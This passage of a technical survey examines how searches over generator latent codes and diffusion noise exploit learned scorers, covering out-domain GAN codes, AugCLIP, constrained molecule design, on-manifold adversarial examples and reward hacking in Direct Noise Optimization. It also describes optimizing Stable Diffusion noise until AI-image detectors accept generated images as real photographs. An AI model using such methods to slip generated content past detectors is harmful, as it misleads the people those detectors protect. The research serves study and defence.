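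The size of the space helps explain the drift. Adding random noise of standard deviation σ to each of a code's n entries raises the expected squared distance from the centre by nσ², which is 18 times as much for 9,216 entries as for 512. MAP-Elites also accepts any image into an empty cell, however low its score, so the penalty lowered the reported totals without keeping the bad codes out of the collection.

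The starting code can strongly affect the images a search produces. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong et al., 2021) used CLIP to search BigGAN's codes for images that match a caption. When the class embedding started as random Gaussian numbers, the images were still noise after the search. Starting from the embeddings of actual ImageNet categories gave much more natural images.

### Digits from a face generator

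In these cases the codes are unusual, and one might hope to detect the problem by inspecting them. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, show that this can fail. They chose a target image unlike a GAN's training data and searched for a code that reproduces it, by minimizing

d(x*, G(z)) + ρ(z),

where x* is the target, d measures the difference between two images, and ρ is a penalty on unusual codes. For a normal prior, ρ compares the averages of the entries of z and of their second, third and fourth powers with the values expected under N(0, 1), which are 0, 1, 0 and 3.

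Pasquini and colleagues call the resulting codes out-domain latent vectors. Given these codes, a Progressive GAN trained only on celebrity faces produced images that were not faces, including a handwritten digit. When they moved gradually from one such code to another, none of the images in between was a face either.

The measurements used smaller GANs that produce 32-by-32-pixel images. The 128 targets were handwritten characters, faces, shoes and photographs from categories absent from the training data. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with codes of 512 numbers reproduced them with a mean squared error of 0.0037, or a typical error of about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With codes of 100 numbers, the typical error was about 0.10. All of these codes passed a statistical test of whether their entries could have come from N(0, 1).

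Fixing the category did not prevent the attack on GANs that take a category as a separate input. Pasquini and colleagues found a code for every target under every category, though the errors were larger. The variety of the training images mattered more. A GAN trained on digits with coloured backgrounds could not reproduce the targets, and its typical error was about 0.21 even with a code of 512 numbers. GANs with one architecture also resisted the attack when trained on CIFAR-10, and the researchers could only conjecture that the architecture was the reason.

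Containment therefore fails for several of these generators, even among codes that pass the test. The test treats the entries of z as a pool of numbers and ignores their arrangement, which determines the picture. Random sampling would almost never produce an arrangement that breaks containment, but an optimizer can search for one. These searches had a chosen image as their target, though, so they show what the generators can produce, not where a learned scorer's gradient would lead. The small GANs were also an easy case, because their codes have 512 numbers, a sixth as many as the 3,072 values in their images.

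### Decoders that can draw almost anything

The VAE decoder in a latent diffusion model is flexible by design because it has to reproduce all kinds of images closely. The diffusion model supplies most of the knowledge about which codes make plausible pictures. *Referee Can Play* (2024) describes a search over this VAE's codes alone, starting from random noise, with a vision-language model scoring how well the image matches the text. To improve fidelity, the paper proposes adding gradients from Score Distillation Sampling, which adds noise to the current code, has a diffusion model predict the noise, and uses the prediction error to move the code towards more plausible images. The realism then comes partly from the diffusion model and only partly from the limited range of images the decoder can produce.

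If a decoder could reproduce every image exactly, its range would contain every adversarial example, and searching its codes would only be a change of coordinates. Real decoders are less accurate. A GAN with a typical error of 0.06, for example, cannot reproduce a given adversarial pattern that changes each pixel value by 1/255, or about 0.004. But the search can use any change within the generator's range that raises the score.

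### A rising score and an unchanged dog

Liu and colleagues found such changes in BigGAN. They first tested CLIP without a generator by applying Goodfellow and colleagues' signed gradient step to the pixels of a natural image. The result looked almost identical to the original but had a much higher CLIP score for the caption. They then asked whether a search over BigGAN's codes would avoid this problem.

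The search started from a code that produced a dog, and the caption was "A photo of a cat". The CLIP score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours. Liu and colleagues describe the search as stuck near its starting point while it raised the score spuriously. Because the image barely changed, this failure was closer to a realistic image getting a wrongly high score than to a search drifting into strange pictures.

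Their remedy, AugCLIP, averages the CLIP score over copies of the image that have been randomly recoloured, shifted, resized or partly cut out, much as some pixel searches shift an image before scoring it. With AugCLIP as the target, the search from the same starting code soon turned the dog into a white cat. The ordinary CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both searches, but the AugCLIP score rose much less when the search targeted ordinary CLIP, so only AugCLIP distinguished the cat from the recoloured dog.

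The full FuseDream method also starts by scoring 10,000 random codes with AugCLIP. It keeps the best few and searches over both these codes and the weights of a sum that combines them. Adjusting the weights allows large moves, which help the search escape low peaks in the score. Liu and colleagues generated images for 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and tested whether a model could pick out each image's caption from among 99 unrelated ones. They ran the test with CLIP and with an older image-text retrieval model that FuseDream had not used as a target.

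| Images | Accuracy with CLIP | Accuracy with the retrieval model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep, an earlier search of BigGAN against CLIP | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream, combining 10 codes | 98.5% | 66.1% |
| DM-GAN, a generator whose training used the retrieval model | 65.5% | 91.9% |

BigSleep's images score 9 points higher than real photographs with CLIP but 40 points lower with the retrieval model. DM-GAN shows the reverse pattern because its developers trained it to score well with the retrieval model. A generated image can deserve a higher score than a photograph if it illustrates the caption more plainly than a cluttered snapshot does, but that cannot explain BigSleep's low score with the retrieval model.

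FuseDream does far better than BigSleep on this independent check, with accuracy only slightly below that of the photographs. Its FID is also better, at 21.9 against 66.5. AugCLIP explains only part of the improvement, because the two methods also start and run their searches differently. When accuracy is measured with CLIP, FuseDream is still about 16 points above the photographs, which suggests that some exploitation remains.

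The generator's limits also caused failures. BigGAN learned from pictures that mostly show a single object, and for "a dog near a boat" the search returned a boat with a dog-like sail. The search space had excluded images that matched the prompt along with the noise, so Liu and colleagues had to enlarge it. They got both objects by generating two images and searching for codes that would let them paste one into the other.

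### Keeping codes near the prior

The simplest safeguard is to limit the code's length. In k dimensions, nearly all samples from N(0, I) have a length close to √k, which is about 22.6 for k = 512. A penalty on the squared length pulls codes towards zero, where samples hardly ever fall, while a maximum length rules out only codes that are too long. People using BigGAN commonly keep each entry of z between −2 and 2. This limit is loose, because a code with every entry at −2 or 2 is twice as long as a typical sample.

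The toy generator G(z) = (z, 0.1z), whose range is tilted slightly away from the real images, shows the downside of such a penalty. If we subtract λz²/2 from the score and ignore the spike, the search stops where −2(z − 1) + 0.5 − λz = 0, which gives z = 2.5/(2 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Final z | Score before the penalty | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.56 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
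| 2 | 0.625 | 0.17 | −0.14 |

A mild penalty lowers the score slightly and improves the image, but a strong one makes the image worse than no penalty at all. It pulls z towards the average image, which removes score gains that reflect real improvements as well as those that come from exploiting the scorer. Choosing λ well requires some measure of true quality, which is not available during the search.

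Pasquini and colleagues' experiments show how much a prior penalty restricts a search. For the CIFAR-10 GAN with a latent code of 512 numbers, the penalty raised the mean squared error of the reproduced targets from 0.0027 to 0.0037, but the GAN still produced recognizable copies of images it should not have been able to make.

Harada and colleagues instead limit each step to directions in which the mapping network M spreads out its codes. They decompose the Jacobian of M into singular vectors and singular values. Each singular value σᵢ measures how far w moves in direction i when z changes by one unit, and the method allows w to move by at most σᵢ in that direction per step. It then updates z and recomputes w = M(z), so w stays in the range of M. Images stayed realistic in the aesthetic and CLIP searches, even with higher learning rates than in the ordinary search.

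The limits make the search less direct. In the experiments with random directions, the steps first pointed towards the target, then gradually turned away as the limits took effect. Doubling the limits made the images worse for a while and aligned the steps less well with the target. The method also needs a z for every w, so it cannot be used with W+ codes that have none. Nor can it fix a generator that sometimes makes bad images from ordinary codes. Harada and colleagues saw some unrealistic images when using it.

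### Molecules, where software can check the output

Judging whether a picture is realistic is partly subjective, but software can check whether a string describes a possible molecule. Chemists write molecules as text in a notation called SMILES, which has strict rules, such as that every ring that opens must close. With a VAE trained on these strings, chemists can design molecules by searching the latent space, and the share of invalid strings shows how often the search has gone wrong.

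*Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design* (Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato, 2017) studied a VAE with codes of 56 numbers, trained on about 249,000 drug-like molecules. The search used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores found so far and next tests the codes with the highest expected improvement. The statistical model has little information about regions far from the tested codes, so the expected improvement can be high where the decoder produces nonsense.

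To check whether this was happening, Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato took codes of training molecules, added noise of about 1, 10 or 50 per cent, and decoded each code 500 times. The share of valid strings fell as the noise grew, and was lowest for the codes chosen by Bayesian optimization. Far from the training data, the decoder often produced methane, whose SMILES string is the single letter C, the most common character in the notation. That string passes the validity check, but methane is useless as a drug. They therefore also required strings of at least five characters, and loosely called the molecules that passed both checks drug-like.

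They then trained a classifier to predict whether a code would decode to a drug-like molecule in more than 20 per cent of attempts. Its positive examples came from the training molecules and its negative ones from random points in the latent space. The constrained search maximizes

expected improvement at z × probability that z decodes properly.

More than 80 per cent of the codes tested by the constrained search produced drug-like molecules, compared with less than 5 per cent for the original search. Its advantage in distinct new molecules was much smaller, possibly in part because it found the same molecules repeatedly. Many of the original search's successes also seemed to be partly decoded strings that were barely long enough to count.

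The constraint also improved the scores. On a common measure of drug-likeness, the average new molecule ranked at the 79th percentile of the training data, up from the 11th. An invalid string has no chemical properties to measure, so leaving the valid region only wastes tests. An image scorer, however, can score static, sometimes very highly, so a similar constraint could lower the score while improving the images.

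The classifier depends on a form of decoder uncertainty, since the decoder handles a code badly if the code decodes properly only occasionally. Where no validity check exists, one could train several decoders and penalize codes on which their outputs disagree. This would probably lose some good designs, because decoders may also disagree about molecules that are valid but new.

None of this corrects the score itself. One of Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato's objectives rewards a high logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. They used it for comparison with earlier work, but note that a drug's logP should be kept within a certain range, not maximized. With the constraint, the average new molecule rose from the 36th to the 92nd percentile on this objective, which may have made the molecules worse candidates. Another experiment used a neural network to predict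 how efficiently a molecule would convert light into power. The average new molecule scored above the 90th percentile of the training data, but that score is only a prediction, not evidence that the molecules would work well in a solar cell.

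## Scorer errors found among realistic images

A scorer can give a valid design the wrong score, as may have happened with the solar-cell molecules. To test whether this happens with images, researchers need to confine the search to realistic ones, which nobody can guarantee for photographs. Some researchers therefore use artificial data whose manifold they know exactly.

Most of these studies test classifiers. They start from an input that the classifier classifies correctly and look for a nearby point on the manifold that it misclassifies, called an on-manifold adversarial example. If someone used the classifier's output for the wrong category as a score, that point would be an on-manifold exploit.

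### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, used a task in which a network has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space a point belongs to. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, and their surfaces make up the data manifold. The correct answer is never in doubt, because it depends only on the point's distance from the centre.

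They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones, on which it made no mistakes. Then they ran gradient ascent on the network's error, moving the point back onto its sphere after every step. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from where it started. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

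The search stayed entirely within the set it was confined to and still found errors that a test on 20 million points had missed. In the toy case, gradient ascent hardly ever reached the spike because the spike was far from most starting points. But in 500 dimensions, errors can be extremely rare and still be close to almost every point.

The reason is that a sphere in many dimensions has nearly all its surface close to any given equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose a network misclassifies 1 per cent of the sphere. The errors are furthest from the average point if they all lie in a cap around one pole. To cover 1 per cent of the surface, the cap must reach down to 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, a height of just 0.10. In general,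 if the network misclassifies a share μ of the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of standard normal draws fall. Cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 1 in 10 million only raises this limit from 0.10 to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three different designs, and all came close to the limit for their error rates.

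They also studied a simpler network whose errors they could calculate. It has 500 coefficients and classifies every point correctly only if all of them lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, although more than half of its coefficients were outside that range. At a typical point the errors from these coefficients cancel out, but a search can look for a point where they add up. With 50 million training points, the same network learned to classify every point correctly. A network can therefore avoid errors on this manifold, but testing it on random points cannot show that it has.

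Real images may be less prone to this problem than the spheres. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1 per cent of the images at an average distance of 6.59. The errors of an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent were at a distance of about 1.3. Digits vary mostly along a few directions, whereas the spheres extend equally in all directions, so the geometry of digits does not force errors to be close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably does not by itself explain practical adversarial examples.

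### A limit for every classifier

A similar argument applies to generators that start from Gaussian codes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that every image is G(z) for a code z drawn from N(0, I), and that no category covers more than half of the images. They also assume that G is smooth. In the simplest version, this means that moving the code by a distance s moves the image by at most Ls, for some constant L. Then for any classifier at all, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η, without leaving the generator's range, is at least

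1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, the bound is 1 − 1.253 × 0.135 ≈ 0.83. With codes of 512 numbers, L = 1, and images scaled so that their average length equals that of the codes, about 22.6, a change of length 2 is enough to alter the label of at least 83 per cent of images. That change is 9 per cent of the average image length. If the change is measured in the code instead of the image, the bound needs no smoothness assumption.

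A classifier whose label depends only on whether the first entry of z is positive illustrates where the limit comes from. Changing the label means moving that entry past zero, and about 95 per cent of normal draws lie within 2 of zero. No other way of dividing the codes into two equal categories keeps them further from the boundary on average.

The theorem concerns changes of label, which are not always errors. It applies even to a perfect classifier, which also has to change its answer somewhere. Fawzi and colleagues point out that it would apply to people too. They argue that if human vision withstands small changes to an image, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional code.

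However, the inequality behind the theorem also applies to exploits. If a set of codes has probability Φ(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the codes within a distance η of that set have probability at least Φ(a + η). Suppose that one code in a million produces an image that a scorer badly overrates. Since Φ(−4.75) is about one in a million, at least half of all codes lie within 4.75 of such an exploit. That is a long way when the code is a single number, as in the toy case, but when the code has 512 numbers, it is about a fifth of a typical code's length, and two random codes are about 32 apart.

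This makes no assumptions about the scorer, but it shows only that an exploit is nearby, not that the gradient leads to it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) adds that most theoretical and practical work on adversarial examples concerns untargeted changes, where any wrong label counts as success. But someone maximizing a score needs a change in one particular direction.

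### Letters and squiggles

People can't judge points on a sphere by eye, so those points can't show whether a person would have made the same mistake. Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset of images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter, and gradient ascent can adjust the amount of each transformation without leaving the manifold or changing which letter is shown.

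The researchers first searched pixel space for adversarial examples and projected each one back to the nearest image on the manifold. This almost always recovered the original picture, so the pixel changes were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Searches along the manifold also found errors, but these were significantly harder to find. On handwritten characters, where the researchers approximated the manifold with a generator, an on-manifold change might remove the tail of an 8, while pixel changes looked like random noise.

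As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, the classifier's test error fell and on-manifold searches succeeded less often, but the success rate of pixel searches hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, meaning mistakes on inputs that the data distribution could have produced. Training on such examples significantly reduced test error on FONTS, especially when there were few training images.

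A scorer's accuracy on new images therefore indicates how easily a search will find on-manifold exploits, but it is little help in predicting off-manifold ones. Even for on-manifold exploits it is an imperfect guide, because the sphere networks had errors too rare for any practical test to detect.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, examined these mistakes more closely. Their images show a curved line, and the network is trained to detect whether the line crosses itself. Software computes the right answer from the curve's coordinates, so the researchers could recompute it after every change. In the main experiment, each curve had a code of 1,200 numbers, and the network trained on about 66 million images, seeing each only once.

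The network classified 98.75 per cent of new images correctly. A pixel search reduced this to 12.86 per cent with changes that were very hard to see. Kindermans and Staats tried nine limits on the size of the change in the search over codes, and the most damaging one still left accuracy at 94.8 per cent. Larger changes did less harm, because they often altered the true answer or turned the curve into one that was easier to classify. A tight limit therefore does not fully explain why the search over codes had so little effect.

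Most of the remaining mistakes were on difficult images. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each image's code would have to move before the true answer changed. The answer changed within the smallest distance they tested for about 6 per cent of ordinary images, compared with 53 per cent of the images that the network misclassified without any attack. The figure for images from the latent search fell between these two. Kindermans and Staats describe the latent-search images as ambiguous to people, with crossings that are hard to spot, but they base this on their own inspection and not on labels from a panel.

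This is the best evidence for harmlessness, the claim that whatever a search finds on the manifold is acceptable, but it comes from very favourable conditions, with exact labels and practically unlimited images. With only about 33,000 training images, the same network was 89.35 per cent accurate. Preference scorers learn from votes on questions that have no exact answer, and the one described earlier learned from around 5 million votes. Also, a search for a wrong label can stop as soon as it crosses the classifier's boundary, where the mistake may be minor, but a search for a high score keeps going and may end at a much more serious error.

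### How much further a search has to go on the manifold

To compare pixel and latent searches fairly, both changes must be measured in the same way. Fawzi and colleagues did this using a GAN with 100-dimensional latent codes. Starting from generated images, they looked for the smallest change that altered a classifier's label, first among images the GAN could produce and then without restriction. They measured both changes in pixel space, as a fraction of the average image norm. The table gives the size of change that was enough to alter the label for a quarter of the images.

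| Classifier and data | Within the GAN's range | Any pixel change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, photographs of house numbers | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 3.1% | 1.1% | 3 |
| ResNet-101, house numbers | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4 |

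Altering the label took a change 2 to 30 times as large when the image had to stay in the range. The angles that Peng and colleagues measured for face-recognition networks suggested a factor of about six, within that span. The on-manifold changes were still small. On CIFAR-10, less than 1 per cent of the image's length was enough, whereas the theorem would allow a classifier to withstand changes of up to 10 per cent for the same share of images. These networks are therefore much more fragile on the manifold than the theorem requires. Fawzi and colleagues did not check whether each new label was wrong, but such small changes seem unlikely to have altered what many of the images showed.

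### A result that seems to conflict

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) conclude that on-manifold examples fool classifiers more often than off-manifold ones. They searched the latent codes of generators that take the category as an input, and compared the results with those of pixel searches. Their accuracy figures are below, where lower values mean a more successful search.

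| Data and training | Accuracy under pixel search | Accuracy under latent search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| MNIST digits, adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

For networks with ordinary training, the latent search did more damage only on CIFAR-10, and only by 2 percentage points. Much of the apparent conflict with Stutz and colleagues comes from the limits on the searches. Stutz and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 for both pixels and latent codes, although the units differ. That limit is generous for pixels, and a latent search with a looser limit might have succeeded more often. Xiao and colleagues used the same pixel limit on MNIST, and there the pixel search did better, as Stutz and colleagues would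 have predicted. On CIFAR-10 their pixel limit was 8/255, about a tenth as large. They chose the latent limits by the quality of the generated images, and acknowledge that the resulting image can be far from the original. A latent search that is allowed to make large visible changes can beat a pixel search restricted to small ones, even if errors are much denser off the manifold.

Xiao and colleagues also compared searches that had the same limit on how far they could move an image. One search could use only the 500 directions in which a category's training images vary most, and another only the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 12 per cent with the high-variance directions and 22 per cent with the low-variance ones. A search that could use any direction lowered it to about 5 per cent.

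This comparison is fairer, but it approximates the manifold very crudely. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance, so a flat space of 500 directions contains many images that look nothing like photographs. Stutz and colleagues used either the exact manifold or generators with codes of ten numbers. A search with 500 free directions naturally finds more errors than one with ten, and some of its "on-manifold" errors are probably slightly off the real manifold.

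The gap is much larger for adversarially trained networks, and different limits cannot fully explain it. These networks had learned to withstand pixel searches, and that protection did not carry over to latent searches. Training against latent searches did not protect against pixel searches either. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had an accuracy of 26.66 per cent under a latent search but only 3.21 per cent under a pixel search. Similarly, Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial training made their Wide ResNet withstand pixel changes ten times as large as before, but on-manifold changes only 1.4 times as large.

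Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, found the same with a different method. They compared five classifiers on each of three image datasets, limiting latent changes by how probable each would be as random noise. Training on noisy images let a face classifier withstand pixel changes about 3.5 times as large. Across the classifiers, however, robustness to latent changes was associated with ordinary accuracy and not with robustness to pixel changes. So a scorer robust to pixel noise may still be easy to exploit through a generator.

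### When the generator stands in for the manifold

An error in a generator's range often proves little about realistic images, because a learned generator only approximates the true manifold. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a face generator can produce a handwritten digit, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their on-manifold examples for photographs of faces are not very realistic. Fawzi and colleagues extend their theorem to generators that only approximate the true distribution, but that version allows any change to the image, so the nearby image with a different label may lie off the manifold.

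This objection does not apply to the spheres, FONTS or the squiggles, because their manifolds are exact. All three show that on-manifold errors occur even without a faulty generator. It is harder to establish how common these errors are for photographs, because a bad generator can make a scorer look worse than it is, and a generator that leaves out some realistic images can hide errors.

Some defences remove off-manifold errors by replacing each incoming image with the closest one a generator can produce, and classifying that instead. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, if the replacement is always the closest one, the smallest pixel change that fools the new classifier is at least half as large as the smallest on-manifold change that fools the original. This improves robustness when off-manifold changes are the main weakness, but it cannot correct the classifier's mistakes on the manifold.

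Defense-GAN is a well-known defence of this kind. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested such methods by searching for pairs of latent codes whose images are similar but get very different outputs from the classifier. A version of this search that stays close to real test images reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on handwritten digits to 3 per cent. Its developers had claimed 96 per cent, and an earlier attack had reduced it to 55 per cent.

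The result does not isolate on-manifold errors, because Defense-GAN searches for the closest image by gradient descent and may not find it, and the attack can exploit that failure too. The permitted change was also larger than the limit of 0.0051 per pixel suggests. That figure is the total distance divided by the 784 pixels, and it corresponds to a typical change of about 0.14 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Jalal and colleagues also note that neither image in a pair found by the basic search is guaranteed to be realistic.

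They then used the pairs, along with ordinary adversarial training, to train a digit classifier. Its accuracy under pixel changes of a fixed total size was 96.26 per cent, compared with 91.88 per cent for the best earlier method. Searching a generator's codes can therefore also help to make a scorer more robust.

### Whether the right answer changed too

Suppose a search starts from a handwritten 5 and ends with an image that the classifier labels a 6. If the image looks like a 6, the classifier is right. In pixel searches, researchers usually assume that a small enough change cannot alter the true label. But a small change to a latent code can turn a 5 into a 6, so this assumption doesn't hold for latent searches.

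Stutz and colleagues require the original label to remain the most probable one for the changed image under the true data distribution. Nobody can compute that probability for real images, so they trained a separate generator for each category and assumed that the generator of 5s produces only 5s. Kindermans and Staats criticize this because categories can overlap. For example, some handwritten 1s and 7s are impossible to tell apart. If the true boundary between two categories runs through the data, separate generators do not capture it, and an ambiguous image counts as a blatant mistake.

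The problem is worse without a separate generator for each category. When Stutz and colleagues trained one generator on all categories, they reduced the latent limit from 0.3 to 0.1, but the true label of some examples still changed. Training on these examples slightly lowered test accuracy because the network was learning wrong answers.

The most direct way to tell whether a scorer has misjudged an image is to ask people what the image shows. According to Jalal and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2018) used generative models to make images that a classifier and a person labeled very differently. With human labels, there is no need to limit how far an image can be from the starting image, because an image that people clearly see as a 5 is a 5 at any distance.

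For an aesthetic or preference scorer, the equivalent question is whether the image deserved its higher score. A better composition and a colour shift that the scorer overvalues can both raise the score, and only independent ratings can distinguish them. Even those ratings may miss an exploit if raters judge each image on its own. For example, the racial shift that Abdel Magid and colleagues found shows up only in a comparison of many images from before and after the search.

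### A test with a diffusion model

Every image from a generator is AI-generated, whatever the search does, so a detector that accepts one as a real photograph is wrong. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, tested two detectors on images from Stable Diffusion. They kept the prompt and the generator's weights fixed and optimized only the initial noise. The detectors recognized the original images for all 1,000 prompts as AI-generated, but for every prompt the search found images that they accepted as real.

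Zhou and colleagues call these images on-manifold because the generator can produce them, but that does not show that they are realistic. The evidence for their realism is that they looked coherent and faithful to the prompt on visual inspection. The researchers tried different starting noise until they had six successful images for each prompt, so the result shows that every prompt had exploits, but not how often a random start leads to one.

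They think the detectors had learned patterns that depend on the initial noise instead of more general traces of the generation process. To test this, they added 6,000 of the new images to the training data, labelled as AI-generated. The retrained detectors were significantly better at recognizing images from generators they had not trained on. As with the letters in FONTS, correcting errors found on the manifold improved accuracy on new data, which suggests that the search had found more than meaningless noise.

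## Searching the initial noise of a diffusion or flow model

The search that defeated Zhou and colleagues' detectors changed only the initial noise of Stable Diffusion. Searching this noise resembles searching a GAN's latent codes, but it rules out far fewer outputs. A GAN's code is much shorter than the image, so most images have no code. A diffusion or flow model starts from as many numbers as it produces, and almost any output can be reached from some noise. Whether the results stay realistic therefore depends on how probable the noise is.

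### From noise to image and back

A diffusion model's sampler starts from Gaussian noise and removes some of it at each of T steps, often 50. In a deterministic sampler, each step depends only on the result of the previous one, so the starting noise z determines the final image M(z). Computing M(z) takes T runs of the same network, and backpropagating through all of them gives the gradient of the image's score with respect to z.

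Backpropagating through the sampling steps is slow because it needs the intermediate results of every step. These usually do not fit in memory, so programs store some and recompute the rest. Ben-Hamu and colleagues report typical times of 5 to 15 minutes per sample, and 30 to 40 minutes for large models. Over many steps the gradient can also explode or vanish. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by searching the noise of distilled generators that need only one step. The search takes 20 to 50 seconds per image.

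### Almost every image has its noise

The map from noise to image is invertible, as Ben-Hamu and colleagues observe, because a flow model moves each point along a path set by a differential equation, and these paths never meet. Running the equation backwards from any image, even a photograph with an adversarial pattern added, gives the single noise vector that produces it.

For most diffusion and flow models, the range excludes very little. But in a latent diffusion model, the equation runs in the compressed space of an autoencoder, so the decoder still loosely limits the final image. Distilled one-step generators need not be invertible.

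The toy images with coordinates t and u show what is left. Suppose that real images have a little variation in u, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An ideal flow model then computes

M(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01z₂).

The pixel search described earlier ended at u = 50. This generator can also produce that image, from z₂ = 5,000, so the only protection is that such a value is extremely improbable under a standard normal distribution. Even u = 0.05 needs z₂ = 5, which a random draw exceeds about three times in ten million. If the search subtracts z₂²/2 from the score as a penalty on improbable noise, it stops at z₂ = 0.05, where u is only 0.0005.

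### Why the gradient favours directions in which data vary

A search through this generator drifts slowly even without a penalty because, as in the earlier change of coordinates, the step in u is 10,000 times smaller than in a pixel search with the same step size. Ben-Hamu and colleagues derive a general version of this effect.

A partly denoised image x_t could have come from many different clean images x₁. An ideally trained network can compute their average, x̂(x_t). Its derivative is

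∂x̂/∂x_t = (α_t/σ_t²) · Var(x₁ | x_t),

where α_t and σ_t are the weights of the image and the noise at time t, and Var is the covariance matrix of the clean images that x_t could have come from. If those images all agree in some direction, changing x_t in that direction has no effect on the average. The sampler's Jacobian J is a product of terms built from these matrices, one for each step. It therefore stretches changes in directions where plausible images differ and shrinks the others.

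In one example, the search looked for an image that matched 90 per cent of the pixels of a target photograph, using a generator set to produce bulbuls, a family of songbirds. The intermediate images were pictures of other kinds of bulbul rather than noise.

The derivation assumes a network with the lowest possible training loss and an infinitesimal step. Real networks come close to this ideal only on inputs like their training data, and a long search can move z to regions with almost no training examples. The result is therefore more reliable for the start of a search than for its end.

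### Where typical noise lies

Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model, starts from 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 random numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The square of each has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the squared length of the whole vector has a mean of 16,384 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 16,384) ≈ 181. The length itself is close to √16,384 = 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so practically every draw has a length between 125 and 131.

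The densest point of the distribution is nevertheless the vector of zeros, where the density is e^8,192 times as high as at length 128. Draws never fall there because the region around it has so little volume, so the penalty on squared length that works in the toy case has the same drawback here as for GAN codes. When Tang and colleagues gave the vector of zeros to Stable Diffusion v1.5, the resulting image showed nothing discernible. Both Ben-Hamu and colleagues and Eyring and colleagues instead reward a probable length, by adding a multiple of

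K(z) = (n − 1)·log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2,

where n is the number of entries. This is highest at ‖z‖ = √(n − 1), which is almost exactly 128 here.

Checking an image by its density under a flow model is risky, because a damaged image can have a higher density than the original. When Ben-Hamu and colleagues replaced a square in the middle of a photograph with zeros, their model's estimate of the negative log-likelihood fell from 2.02 to 1.84 bits per value. A lower value means a higher density, and over the image's 49,152 values, the difference makes the damaged picture's density more than 2^8,800 times as high.

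A noise vector can have the right length and still be atypical. A vector whose entries are all 1 has a length of exactly 128, and so does a vector with one entry of 128 and zeros elsewhere. Tang and colleagues drew a random vector with a quarter of the usual number of entries and repeated it four times. The result still had a length of about 128, but it produced a poor image. Checking the length can also miss smaller departures. Adding 0.05 to every entry of a typical vector changes its length from 128 to about 128.16, well within the normal spread, but raises the average entry to about 0.05, which is more than six times the average's standard deviation of 1/128.

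### Direct Noise Optimization

Tang and colleagues call their search Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) and distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In one, the search exploits a shortcut in the scorer and finds images that score highly but hardly differ from the generator's ordinary samples. In the other, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the images are no longer ones that the original generator would produce. They study only this second kind and trace it to improbable noise, on which the generator's network can make large errors.

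Their simplest example is a small diffusion model that produces points on a ring with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2. The score is highest at the point (1.4, 1.4), well outside the ring. After 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on the noise, every point had left the ring.

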